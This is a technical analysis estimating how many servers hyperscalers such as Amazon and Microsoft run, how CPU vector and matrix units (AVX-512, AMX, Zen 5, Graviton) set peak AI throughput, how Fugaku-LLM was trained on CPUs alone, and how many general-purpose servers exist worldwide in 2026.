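Amazon's servers can be estimated by counting its data centers. AWS groups them into "availability zones", each of which had between one and six data centers in 2014. In November 2023 Amazon had 102 zones. If each zone had one data center of 50,000 servers, Amazon would have 5.1 million servers. If each had six data centers of 80,000 servers, the upper figure that Constellation Research reports, Amazon would have 49 million, more than the rough total of 43 million for the whole world in 2018. Without the actual number of data centers, this method shows little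 more than that Amazon probably has millions of servers.

A data center's power capacity is easier to find out than its number of servers, because power companies and planning authorities deal with it. But the power per server, which is needed to convert one into the other, keeps changing. Hamilton once assumed 46,000 servers in an 8-megawatt data center, or about 175 watts each. He later told DatacenterDynamics that the best size was 25 to 32 megawatts, with 50,000 to 80,000 servers, or 400 to 500 watts each. A 100-megawatt site would have 575,000 servers by the first assumption and 200,000 to 250,000 by the second.

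Pilz and Heim call power one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity but warn that hardware differs in efficiency between sites and improves over time, and that cooling uses part of the power. Accelerators make power a less reliable proxy for CPU capacity, because a server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, as much as 20 to 25 of the servers Hamilton described. Arm, a British processor designer, estimates that the number of CPU cores per gigawatt in AI data centers will rise from 30 million to 120 million as AI agents give CPUs more work, according to TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance*.

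After Ballmer's speech, Hamilton calculated that a million servers would equate to 15 to 30 large data centers, 300 megawatts and $4.25 billion of capital, according to High Scalability's *Steve Ballmer Says Microsoft has Over 1 Million Servers*. In principle, the same ratio can be used to estimate a company's server count from its spending. ByteDance planned to spend about 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion, on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). At Hamilton's rate, that would buy 7 million servers, over a third of the world's annual shipments.

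This is not credible, because an accelerated server costs far more than an ordinary one. The method worked better when nearly all servers were alike. By 2024, O'Connell and colleagues expected AI-optimized servers to make up close to 60% of hyperscalers' server spending.

*Shipments and useful lives.* The early counts multiplied shipments by lifetime. The same method works for one company if we know its share of shipments and how long it keeps its servers. Annual accounts give some indication of the lifetime, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life and companies have to disclose the period they use.

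In his 2014 slides, Hamilton spread the cost of servers over three years. Amazon lengthened the period in its accounts from three years to four in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024, then cut it back to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI technology was changing quickly. Microsoft went from four years to six in the financial year that began in July 2022. Google's parent, Alphabet, went from three years to four in 2021 and six in 2023, and Meta reached five and a half in 2025.

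Doubling the assumed lifetime roughly doubles the estimated fleet. But a longer lifetime in a company's accounts doesn't prove that it began keeping servers longer, since it may already have been running older servers for years. The accounting change also distorts any estimate based on the yearly depreciation charge. A $6,000 server adds $2,000 a year to that charge over three years but $1,000 a year over six, so the charge can fall while the fleet stays the same. A partial check from outside the accounts comes from O'Connell and colleagues, who expected hyperscalers to replace 20% of their general-purpose servers in 2024. At that rate, a full replacement takes five years.

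The company's share of shipments is harder to find. Shares of cloud revenue are a poor substitute because they depend on prices and leave out the servers that hyperscalers use for themselves.

### A range for Microsoft

Microsoft is the best candidate for a worked estimate because we can start from its 2021 count of four million servers in 200 data centers, an average of 20,000 each. According to its website, Microsoft Datacenters, the company now has more than 500 data centers. At the same average, 500 data centers would hold 10 million servers.

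That is probably too high for general-purpose servers, because many of the new data centers are for AI, and a building full of accelerated servers has far fewer machines for the same power. If all 300 additional data centers are for AI, and Microsoft has replaced its old servers one for one, it still has about 4 million general-purpose servers. If half of the additional data centers are for general-purpose servers, it has 7 million.

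So a reasonable range is 4 to 10 million, with 7 million as a rough middle. The true number could be below 4 million, because one new server can replace two or more old ones. The definition of a data center may also have changed between the two counts, for example to include more small or leased sites.

We can check this range against shipments. If servers last six years, Microsoft would have to buy about 0.7 million a year to maintain a fleet of 4 million, or 1.7 million a year for a fleet of 10 million. Cloud data centers took about 9.5 million servers in 2025, so Microsoft's share would be between 7% and 18%. Neither share is implausible for a company with about a fifth of the cloud market, so the check doesn't narrow the range, though it does make a fleet of 20 or 30 million very unlikely.

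### Processors of their own

According to TrendForce, Intel long made more than 95% of data center CPUs, but its lead began to shrink in 2021. Cloud companies have since started designing their own chips using technology licensed from Arm, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them.

Amazon launched its Graviton line of Arm-based CPUs in 2018. Microsoft followed with Cobalt in November 2023 and Google with Axion in April 2024. Among the latest versions, Graviton5 has 192 cores, Cobalt 200 has 132, and the largest Axion machine that TrendForce lists for 2026 has 96. Companies without a comparable line can buy Arm-based chips from other suppliers. Meta is among the first customers for Arm's own CPU, and Alibaba and ByteDance are among the early partners for Nvidia's Vera CPU.

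Amazon has gone furthest. In December 2025 it reported in *Fifth generation chip provides the best price performance* that Graviton had made up more than half of the CPU capacity added to AWS for the third year in a row. A year later it said it had deployed more Graviton capacity over the previous three years than all other processors combined. Since Amazon keeps servers for five or six years, Graviton's share of the CPU capacity now running at AWS is probably near half. Amazon doesn't say in these announcements whether "capacity" means chips, cores or performance.

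Only broader figures are available for the other companies. Jon Peddie Research (2025) reported Arm's claim that nearly half of the computing capacity shipped to major hyperscalers in 2025 used its technology. Arm earns money from these chips, so it has an interest in a high figure. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) forecasts that Arm-based chips will exceed 20% of all server CPUs for the first time in 2026.

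The two claims are roughly compatible. If hyperscalers take 57% of servers and half of those are Arm-based, Arm's share of the world total would be 28%. But Arm's claim is about capacity, while TrendForce's may be about the number of chips, and a chip with many cores adds more to capacity than to a chip count. TrendForce's figure also includes the Arm-based host CPUs in Nvidia's AI racks, so Arm's share of general-purpose servers is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

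*AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in June that Meta planned to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores. By December, Meta was using tens of millions of Graviton cores for its AI agent, Muse. Twenty million cores would take just over 100,000 Graviton5 chips. Meta rents the chips from Amazon, which owns them and keeps them in its data centers, so adding them to Meta's fleet as well would count them twice.

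Graviton, Cobalt and Axion also make it harder to estimate the number of servers from CPU sales. Intel and AMD report what they sell, but Amazon doesn't sell Graviton chips on the open market. A count based on Intel and AMD sales would miss a growing part of the largest fleets.

### One owner, one network, similar machines

A million servers at one hyperscaler differ from a million spread across a hundred thousand offices in three ways that matter for measuring what they could do together.

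Each fleet has one owner, which buys the servers, chooses their software and can move work between them. Many of the servers aren't available for other work, however, because customers have rented them or the company's own services need them.

They are also on one network. AWS builds its own network equipment and connects its sites with private long-distance links, according to Constellation Research. Some companies manage very large numbers of servers as a unit. Tencent's cloud business says it can schedule work on 100,000 servers in a single cluster, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. It also uses a campus of 300,000 servers as an example when describing its building methods. Meta says it aims to treat all its data centers worldwide as one computer.

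Distance limits how much cloud companies can concentrate their servers in one place. Hamilton's slides compare the 1 to 2 milliseconds it takes to save data on a solid-state drive with the 74 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from Los Angeles to New York and back. Outages are another reason cloud companies spread their servers out. Hamilton told DatacenterDynamics that an outage at a very large data center affects too many machines at once, and that most AWS regions have three zones in separate buildings. Microsoft's 4 million servers in 2021 were in more than 60 regions, an average of about 65,000 per region.

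Finally, the machines are similar, because hyperscalers order large numbers of the same design. After Tencent worked with Huawei to standardize its complex mix of server types, installing 20 servers took 10 minutes instead of five hours. A fleet still contains five or six cohorts with Intel, AMD and Arm processors, but that is much less variety than thousands of separate companies would have. Anyone who knew the number of servers of each type could calculate a fleet's peak throughput in an afternoon. However, Amazon publishes the number of cores in a Graviton5 chip but not how many of the chips it runs.

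## How CPUs gained vector and matrix units, 2011 to 2026

Clock rates of server CPUs changed little between 2011 and 2026. Most of the growth in their arithmetic speed came from more cores and more operations per core in each cycle. A core in an Intel server CPU could do 16 FP32 operations per cycle in 2011 and 64 in 2017. Since 2023, most of Intel's new server CPUs have also had a matrix unit in each core that can do 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle. AMD's CPUs up to 2025 and Amazon's Graviton chips have nothing comparable, so a fleet's core count is a poor guide to its matrix throughput unless we also know what type of cores it has.

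### What a core does in one cycle

A vector instruction combines two registers full of numbers pair by pair, and a core with several vector units can start several of these instructions in the same cycle. For matrix work, the peak is therefore:

**operations per cycle = vector units × numbers per register × 2**

The 2 is there because modern units multiply and add in one step. Intel raised each of the three terms in turn.

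Before 2011, vector registers were 128 bits wide and held four FP32 numbers. In its optimization manual, Intel (2023) describes a core from that period with one circuit for multiplying and another for adding, which together could do four multiplications and four additions per cycle, or 8 FP32 operations. In 2011, the AVX instruction set doubled the registers to 256 bits, allowing 16 operations per cycle. Intel's Haswell cores introduced AVX2 in 2013, along with two units that could each multiply and add, which raised the total to 32. AVX-512 reached ordinary Intel servers in 2017 with the Skylake generation, doubling the register width again and the total to 64.

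AVX-512 did not increase the number of operations per cycle on some Skylake servers. Each core has two 256-bit units that combine to act as one 512-bit unit, and Intel added a second 512-bit unit only on some models. The others still do 32 operations per cycle, so assuming that every AVX-512 server has the second unit overstates their total speed.

Intel also added instructions for shorter numbers. With 8-bit integers, a core with AVX-512 can do 256 operations per cycle, according to Intel's *Performance Index* (2026). But 8-bit integers are for inference, which means running a finished model. For training, Intel (2022) recommends BF16, and most of its server CPUs before 2023 had no instructions for it. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that software set to use BF16 on a rented AWS server with a 2021-generation Intel CPU calculated in FP32 instead, without warning.

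### AMD and Arm

AMD's first Zen server CPUs, released in 2017, had 128-bit vector units and did 16 FP32 operations per cycle. Zen 2 doubled this to 32 in 2019. AMD (2024) lists AVX-512 among the additions in Zen 4, which reached servers in 2022. Zen 4's vector circuits stayed 256 bits wide and needed two passes for each 512-bit instruction, so adding AVX-512 did not increase the number of FP32 operations per cycle.

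Zen 5 widened the circuits in 2024. Cohen and Subramony (2024) presented the design for AMD, showing two multiply-add units fed by 512-bit registers. *Zen5 AVX512 Teardown* (2024) found the full width on desktop chips and half of it on some laptop chips, but only presumed that servers had the full width. The Otus measurements confirm that they do, because the Otus servers ran faster than half-width units could.

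Zen 4 and Zen 5 also have BF16 instructions, which double the FP32 rate. *AVX_512 support*, a thread on the laptop maker Framework's forum, reports a test of these instructions on consumer chips that measured about 64 operations per cycle per core on Zen 4 and 128 on Zen 5, as expected from the widths of their units. HotHardware's *AMD Confirms Zen 6 CPUs Will Support AVX512* lists new instructions for the next generation, Zen 6, that were found in programming tools. They include arithmetic in FP16, the other common 16-bit format, but none adds a matrix unit for floating-point numbers.

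Arm's Scalable Vector Extension (SVE) lets the chip's designer choose a register width between 128 and 2,048 bits, and the same program can run at any of these widths. Fujitsu chose 512 bits for the A64FX, the CPU in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) reports that each A64FX core can do 32 operations per cycle on 64-bit numbers, which works out to 64 in FP32 and 128 in FP16.

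Cloud companies' Arm chips have narrower units. Each core in Amazon's Graviton4 has four 128-bit vector units, which together do 32 FP32 operations per cycle. For BF16, Arm has an instruction that multiplies a 2-by-4 block by a 4-by-2 block, each held in a 128-bit register, which takes 32 operations. If all four units can start one of these instructions every cycle, the core does 128 operations per cycle. This upper bound is based on the instruction's definition, and the real rate may be lower. Arm has also defined a true matrix extension, SME. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (Cui and Liu, 2026) names two processors with SME, Fujitsu's planned Monaka-X and the LingKun LX2, neither of which is a cloud company's own chip.

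The table gives peak operations per cycle per core for matrix work. Where the basis is "unit widths", the figure comes from the formula above.

| Core | First chips | FP32 | 16-bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel before AVX | Before 2011 | 8 | – | Unit widths |
| Intel Sandy Bridge (AVX) | 2011 | 16 | – | Unit widths |
| Intel Haswell (AVX2) | 2013 | 32 | – | Unit widths |
| Intel Skylake to Ice Lake servers (AVX-512) | 2017 | 64 (32 on some models) | – | Unit widths |
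| Intel Sapphire Rapids (AMX) | 2023 | 64 | 1,024 (BF16) | Unit widths; Intel for BF16 |
| Intel Granite Rapids (AMX) | 2024 | 64 | 1,024 (BF16, FP16) | Unit widths; Intel for 16-bit |
| AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 | 2019 | 32 | – | Unit widths |
| AMD Zen 4 | 2022 | 32 | 64 (BF16) | Unit widths; consumer-chip test for BF16 |
| AMD Zen 5 | 2024 | 64 | 128 (BF16) | Unit widths; consumer-chip test for BF16 |
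| Fujitsu A64FX | 2020 | 64 | 128 (FP16) | Published 64-bit rate |
| Arm Neoverse V2 (Graviton4) | 2023 | 32 | Up to 128 (BF16) | Unit widths |

CPUs in the same product line can belong in different rows of the table. Intel sells its current Xeon 6 CPUs with two kinds of core. Those with performance cores have AMX and up to 128 cores, while those with efficiency cores have up to 288 cores but nothing beyond AVX2. Even if each efficiency core did the full 32 operations per cycle in the Haswell row, the 288-core chip would do only 9,216 operations per cycle, compared with 88,064 for an 86-core Xeon 6 with AMX.

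### How AMX multiplies tiles

Intel described its matrix unit, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), in 2020 and first shipped it in volume in 2023. The chips that shipped support both 8-bit integers and BF16. This was unclear at first because, as WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations* pointed out, the design allowed a chip to support only one of them.

AMX gives each core eight extra registers called tiles. A tile holds 1 kilobyte, arranged in up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, so it can store a small block of a matrix where a vector register stores one row of numbers. To multiply a large matrix A by a large matrix B in BF16, a program works through them in blocks:

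1. It loads a block of A with 16 rows and 32 columns into one tile, and a block of B with 32 rows and 16 columns into another. Both blocks have 512 numbers of 2 bytes each, which exactly fills a tile.
2. It sets a third tile to zero. This tile will collect a 16-by-16 block of the result in FP32, which also takes exactly 1 kilobyte.
3. One instruction multiplies the two blocks. For each of the 256 positions in the result, it multiplies 32 pairs of numbers and adds the products to the running total in the third tile.
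4. The program loads the next block along the rows of A and the next block down the columns of B, and repeats the multiplication. When it has reached the end of the rows, it writes the finished block to memory.

The instruction in step 3 does 256 × 32 = 8,192 multiplications and the same number of additions, 16,384 operations in total. The core does 1,024 operations per cycle, so the instruction takes 16 cycles. The same core would need 256 cycles to do the same arithmetic in FP32 with AVX-512.

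Keeping the totals in FP32 matters for training, because a sum of thousands of products would lose too much precision in BF16. *TDPBF16PS*, which reproduces the definition of the instruction of the same name, shows that the instruction also requires the numbers from B to be in pairs taken from neighbouring rows. Software has to rearrange B into this layout first, a step called packing.

Loading tiles takes time too, so good programs use each one more than once. Intel's manual recommends a square arrangement, with two tiles for A, two for B and four for results. Each tile of A is multiplied by each tile of B, so four loads supply four multiplications. With four tiles of one matrix and one of the other, the same work takes five loads. Cui and Liu note that the square arrangement occupies all eight tiles, which leaves no room to keep more data next to the matrix unit.

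### From a core to a chip

A CPU with 64 cores, each doing 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second (2.5 GHz), has a peak of 64 × 1,024 × 2.5 × 10⁹ = 1.64 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is 164 trillion operations per second, about a sixth of an H100's peak.

The next table repeats the calculation for other chips. The oldest is Intel's Xeon Platinum 8180, a top server model in 2018, for which I use the clock speed Intel measured under heavy AVX-512 load. The newest chip with AMX is the largest Xeon 6 with performance cores, for which I assume a clock speed of 2.0 GHz.

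| CPU | Cores | Operations per cycle per core | Clock (GHz) | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8180 | 28 | 64 (FP32) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| AMD Zen 5 CPU in Otus | 96 | 128 (BF16) | 2.6 | 32 | 3% |
| 64-core CPU with AMX | 64 | 1,024 (BF16) | 2.5 | 164 | 16% |
| Largest Intel Xeon 6 with AMX | 128 | 1,024 (BF16) | 2.0 | 262 | 26% |

The newest chip's peak is 70 times that of the 2018 chip. It has 4.6 times as many cores. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from AMX and the shorter number format, after a small loss from lower clock speed. A two-socket server has twice the peak of a single chip, so a server with two of the largest Xeon 6 chips has about half the peak of one H100.

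### Clock speed under load

Wide instructions use more power, and the chip has a fixed power budget, so the chip slows down when programs use them heavily. Skylake servers had three maximum speeds: the highest for light work, a lower one for heavy use of AVX2 and the lowest for heavy use of AVX-512. A core can take up to half a millisecond to switch to a lower speed, and it speeds up again about two milliseconds after the heavy work stops.

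Intel's manual shows the effect on a Xeon 8180 system running LINPACK, the test of linear equations that TOP500 uses for its rankings:

| Instructions | Clock (GHz) | Throughput (trillion FLOP/s, 64-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| SSE4.2 (128-bit) | 3.1 | 0.67 |
| AVX | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| AVX2 | 2.5 | 2.03 |
| AVX-512 | 2.1 | 3.26 |

The clock speed fell by a third from the first row to the last, but throughput rose almost fivefold while power draw stayed between 760 and 791 watts. Because the widest instructions run at a slower clock, calculating their peak throughput with the fastest clock would overstate it by almost half.

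At 2.1 GHz, one 28-core chip has a 64-bit peak of 1.88 trillion FLOP/s, so the system must have had at least two. If it had two, LINPACK reached 87% of their combined peak of 3.76 trillion FLOP/s. AI programs gained less from the wider units. Intel reports that deep learning on Skylake ran 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast with AVX-512 as with AVX2, although AVX-512 doubled the number of operations per cycle.

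Newer chips slow down as well. In the Framework forum test, a 16-core Zen 5 chip reached 4.4 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 with eight cores active and 7.9 trillion, 1.8 times as much, with all sixteen. At 128 operations per core per cycle, these results correspond to clocks of 4.3 and 3.8 GHz.

### What AMX servers achieve

In theory, AMX in BF16 is 16 times as fast as AVX-512 in FP32. Measured speedups come close to such theoretical ratios only in small tests that suit the hardware well. On 8-bit integers, where the theoretical ratio is 8, Intel measured AMX as 7.8 times as fast as AVX-512. The two input matrices took up 16 kilobytes each, small enough to fit in the core's fastest cache (memory on the chip itself), and Intel packed one of them before it started timing.

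Results with ordinary software are lower. OmoriYu (2025), an engineer writing for the software company Fixstars, tested AMX with OpenBLAS, a free library for matrix arithmetic. AMX was 11.7 times as fast as AVX-512 on one core but only twice as fast on 112 cores, probably because of lower clock speeds and software not yet well tuned for AMX.

Cui and Liu used Intel's own library, which should be better tuned. Their server had two 32-core Xeon Platinum 8462Y+ chips, from the first generation with AMX. They multiplied square matrices with 1,024 to 32,768 rows and found that, using all 64 cores, BF16 was 3.74 to 5.09 times as fast as FP32.

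This ratio gives a rough upper limit on the fraction of peak. The FP32 calculation can't have exceeded 64 operations per cycle per core. If the clock was the same in both tests, BF16 can't have exceeded 5.09 × 64 = 326 operations per cycle, which is 32% of 1,024. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Claims Sapphire Rapids up to 7X Faster Than AMD EPYC Genoa* lists the chip's base clock as 2.8 GHz. At that speed, the server's peak is 184 trillion FLOP/s, and the 32% limit is 58 trillion. If the chips ran slower with AMX than with AVX-512, the matrix units' utilization was higher than 32% suggests, but the server's throughput was not.

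Those measurements leave out the time for packing. With packing included, BF16 was 1.46 times as fast as FP32 for the smallest matrices and at most 4.34 times as fast. These lower figures are closer to what training would achieve, because training changes the model's parameters at every step and software must pack them again. A finished model's parameters stay the same, so software can pack them once. Packing time matters less for large matrices, where arithmetic takes longer than handling the data.

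Cui and Liu studied whether AMX could speed up calculations that need full FP32 precision. They split each number into three BF16 parts and ran six multiplications in place of one. The results were at least as accurate as ordinary FP32 on random matrices, but on all 64 cores the method was at most 1.34 times as fast. AMX therefore adds very little capacity for work that needs more precision than BF16, though it adds a lot for work that tolerates BF16, as most AI training does.

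A third of peak is near the bottom of the 30 to 50% that large training runs reach on accelerators. But Cui and Liu measured only matrix multiplication on a single server. A whole training run must also do other calculations and exchange data between servers, so it should reach a smaller fraction of peak. The evidence is only two tests on first-generation AMX chips, and better software might raise the figure.

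### The limit set by memory

A matrix unit is only useful if numbers reach it fast enough. The largest Xeon 6 chips with AMX have 12 memory channels. Each channel moves 8 bytes at a time, up to 8.8 billion times per second, so together they can move 845 gigabytes per second. The chip's peak is 262 trillion FLOP/s, so to keep its matrix units busy it has to do about 310 operations for every byte it fetches from memory.

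Whether the chip can reach its peak speed depends on how many tokens it processes together. A BF16 parameter takes up 2 bytes, and the forward pass does 2 operations with it for each token, or one operation per byte. If the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for 310 tokens, the fetching takes as long as the arithmetic. If it generates text one token at a time, it can do only 845 billion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Memory speed therefore severely limits some kinds of inference, but it limits training much less because training handles many tokens at once.

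Older servers needed fewer operations per byte of memory traffic to reach their peak arithmetic speed. A Xeon 8180, whose six slower memory channels supply about 128 gigabytes per second in total, needs only about 30 operations per byte to reach its much lower peak. An H100 needs about 300, nearly the same as the Xeon 6, although the new CPUs have only about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

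Some parts of training benefit little from AMX, however many tokens are processed. To update the parameters, the program reads each one along with its correction, does a few operations and writes the result back. Memory speed limits this update, so the matrix units are idle.

### Models trained on CPUs alone

The largest CPU-only training run with good public details produced Fugaku-LLM, a Japanese language model with 13 billion parameters. Tokyo Tech released it in May 2024 with partners including Fujitsu and RIKEN, the research institute that houses the Fugaku supercomputer (Tokyo Tech, 2024). The team trained the model from scratch on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, each of which is a computer with one A64FX processor.

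By the standard rule, the training took 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 380 × 10⁹ = 3.0 × 10²² FLOP. According to *CORTEX* (2024), a brain-simulation paper that describes the machine, each node has a peak of 6.1 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 12.3 trillion in FP16. Together the nodes had an FP32 peak of 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The training would have taken four days at that peak, 13 days at 30% of it, or 40 days at 10%.

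To get that far, the team had to port a deep learning framework to Fugaku and tune it for the A64FX, which made the computation six times as fast as in earlier work. The team also made communication between nodes three times as fast. According to the announcement, Fugaku could not train a large language model in a realistic time before these changes. A chip's peak performance is therefore of little use without good software, though much of that software already exists for Intel's CPUs.

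The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) noted that the run used only 8.7% of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes and suggested that the whole machine could train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both figures are 11.5 times those of the original run, the same as the ratio of the node counts. But training compute scales with the product of parameters and tokens, so it would rise by a factor of 132, and the whole machine would need 11.5 times as long. If the original run took 40 days, the larger one would take 15 months.

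Intel has also entered Xeon servers in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a standard model to a set quality. These runs use small clusters and much smaller models than Fugaku-LLM, so they are a weaker test of training across thousands of machines.

Fugaku differs from a cloud fleet in both arithmetic and memory. Its chips have no matrix unit, so its nodes are slow by current standards. It would take 324 servers, each with two of the largest Xeon 6 chips, to match the peak 16-bit arithmetic rate of all 13,824 nodes. Each node has only 32 gigabytes of memory, while the Xeon 6 server in *Correlation Is Not Enough* has a terabyte. But Fugaku's memory is fast relative to its arithmetic. Each node can read 1,024 gigabytes per second, so a program needs to do only 12 FP16 operations per byte read to keep the node busy, against 310 on the Xeon.

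The largest difference is the network. Each Fugaku node has direct links to ten neighbours and can send 40.8 gigabytes per second. The network hardware can also add up numbers from many nodes as they pass through it, which is useful because training has to combine the corrections that different machines calculate. *Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025) reports that a sum across 10,000 nodes can take as little as 7 microseconds, presumably for a very small amount of data.

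The AWS servers that Intel rented for a test in 2021 had network links of 25 gigabits (3.1 gigabytes) per second. A full set of FP32 corrections for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 52 gigabytes, which would take 1.3 seconds to send over a Fugaku node's links and 17 seconds over one of those AWS links. Many newer cloud servers have faster links, but their processors are faster too. A Fugaku node can do about 300 FP16 operations in the time it takes to send one byte. With a 25-gigabit link, Cui and Liu's server could do about 59,000 BF16 operations in that time, so it would spend far more of its time waiting for the network unless the training software sent much less data.

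## How many servers and cores are running in 2026

At the end of 2026 the world has roughly 73 million general-purpose servers in operation, with about 130 million CPUs and 7 billion cores. These are central estimates; the server count could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 87 million, and the core count is even less certain. The best recent count covers only the United States and ends in 2024, so a worldwide estimate for 2026 has to be based on shipments.

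### The American count

Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, up from 16.3 million in 2018. In 2024, 4.2 million were accelerated and the other 26.7 million were general-purpose. Nearly all the servers in 2018 were general-purpose.

Rising shipments explain part of this growth. According to Shehabi and colleagues, American buyers received between 2.8 and 3.4 million servers a year from the mid-2000s until 2016, and more than 6.5 million in 2022. In 2024 they received 5.9 million, including just over 1.5 million accelerated servers.

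The rest of the growth comes from a longer assumed lifetime. The Berkeley model assumes that general-purpose servers stay in service for 4.4 years up to 2019, 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 years from 2023. If the lifetime had stayed at 4.4 years, the same shipments would give only about 20.6 million general-purpose servers in 2024 (26.7 × 4.4 ÷ 5.7). The longer lifetime therefore accounts for about 6 million of the 10 million servers added since 2018. The researchers based it on hyperscalers' practice and on figures from IDC and another research firm, Omdia. It fits the longer server lifetimes in the cloud companies' accounts, but nobody has measured across the industry when servers are switched off.

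Smith and colleagues also calculated the split between accelerated and general-purpose servers, by dividing the number of accelerators shipped among servers with two, four or eight GPUs. For custom AI chips, such as Google's, they assumed six per server and counted all shipments worldwide as American, because they had no data on where the chips went. This has little effect on the general-purpose count, because custom chips made up 27% of about 7 million accelerators in 2024, enough for about 0.3 million servers.

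Most of these servers are now in large shared or hyperscale buildings. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that hyperscale and colocation data centers held 74% of American servers in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. The location data are less reliable than the totals. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report estimated that hyperscale data centers alone held 24% of servers in 2014, but newer IDC data lowered that estimate to 8%.

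### From American to world shipments

To extend the count to the whole world, we need global shipment figures, and the firms that track them disagree. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Market Share*, reported for Gartner that vendors shipped 2.94 million servers in the second quarter of 2025, 1.5% fewer than a year earlier. That is a rate of about 12 million a year. Hsiao, at DIGITIMES, puts 2025 shipments at about 17 million.

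IDC's figures can settle which of the two is the outlier. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, published revenue and average prices for the second quarter of 2026, and dividing one by the other gives the number of servers:

1. Total revenue was $166.3 billion. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion and servers with other accelerators $27.5 billion, which leaves $51.4 billion for non-accelerated servers.
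2. The average non-accelerated server cost nearly $13,000, so vendors shipped about 3.95 million of them.
3. The average GPU server cost nearly $170,200, so vendors shipped about 0.51 million of those.
4. Non-accelerated shipments had grown by 16.7% in a year and GPU servers had fallen by 10.8%. The figures for the second quarter of 2025 were therefore about 3.39 million and 0.58 million.

IDC gave no average price for servers with other accelerators, but they can only add to the total. IDC's count for the second quarter of 2025 was therefore at least 4 million, over a third more than Gartner's for the same quarter.

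| Tracker | Servers shipped in Q2 2025 (millions) | Servers shipped in Q2 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner (Kim and colleagues) | 2.94 | – |
| IDC (Stolarski and colleagues), from revenue and prices | At least 4.0 | At least 4.6 |
| DIGITIMES (Hsiao) | About 4.2 (average quarter of 2025) | About 4.9 |

IDC's and DIGITIMES's figures are close, and Gartner's is far below both. The trackers probably differ in how fully they cover servers that hyperscalers buy directly from manufacturers. These unbranded machines were hard to count in the 2010s, and in IDC's figures they made up 54% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The trackers probably also differ in whether they count every computer in a shared chassis or only the chassis. Timing could add to the gap in a single quarter, since a server leaves the factory some weeks before a vendor books the sale.

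If the world bought 12 to 17 million servers every year and each lasted 5.7 years, it would have 68 to 97 million. Two corrections lower this estimate.

The calculation assumes that as many servers were shipped in each earlier year as in the latest one. In the United States, multiplying the 5.9 million servers shipped in 2024 by 5.7 gives 33.6 million, 9% more than Smith and colleagues found by adding up the actual shipments. If the world estimate is too high by a similar proportion, correcting it would lower the range by 6 to 8 million servers.

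The range also includes accelerated servers. IDC's figures suggest that vendors ship about 0.7 million of these a quarter, assuming that 0.1 to 0.2 million of them use custom chips or other non-GPU accelerators. That is about 5.5 million over 2025 and 2026. Adding the 4.2 million in the United States at the end of 2024 gives nearly 10 million. This total omits older accelerated servers in other countries, but that is partly offset because it doesn't subtract servers that have been retired.

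Adding up general-purpose cohorts directly is better because it avoids both corrections. For 2025, IDC's second-quarter data imply about 13.5 million general-purpose servers a year, and DIGITIMES's total, minus 2.7 million accelerated servers, gives about 14 million. For 2021 to 2024, 12 million a year is reasonable. American shipments of general-purpose servers were roughly flat in that period, since the 26.7 million in operation there at the end of 2024 imply average shipments of 4.7 million a year, and the 2024 cohort was slightly below that. At 12 million a year, the world would have had 68 million general-purpose servers at the end of 2024, 39% of them in the United States. That share is believable because the United States had 38% of all servers in 2005 and 36% in 2010.

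### The rush for CPUs in 2026

Demand for general-purpose servers rose sharply in 2026, mainly because of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. According to FactSet (2026), a financial data company, an agent breaks a goal into steps, searches databases, calls other software, runs code, checks the results and decides whether to try again. The language model runs on accelerators, but most of the other steps run on CPUs.

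In January, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) predicted that shipments of all servers would grow by 12.8%, with Google and Microsoft buying more general-purpose machines to run AI services. TrendForce later raised its forecast to nearly 20%, and Hsiao's forecast in May was 19.2%. For general-purpose servers alone, Lee's *AI demand spillover lifts 2026 general-purpose server shipments 10%* reported an expected rise of 10%.

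By then, manufacturers couldn't get enough parts. TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) cut the forecast back to about 13% in April. Buyers had to wait nearly a year for CPUs and circuit boards. The wait for power-management chips was rising from about half a year to as much as 40 weeks. The wait for the small chips that let operators control a server remotely had roughly doubled, to 21 to 26 weeks. Suppliers were prioritizing AI servers, which earn them more. In June, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) raised the forecast again, partly because Amazon and Google were adding servers with their own Arm-based CPUs.

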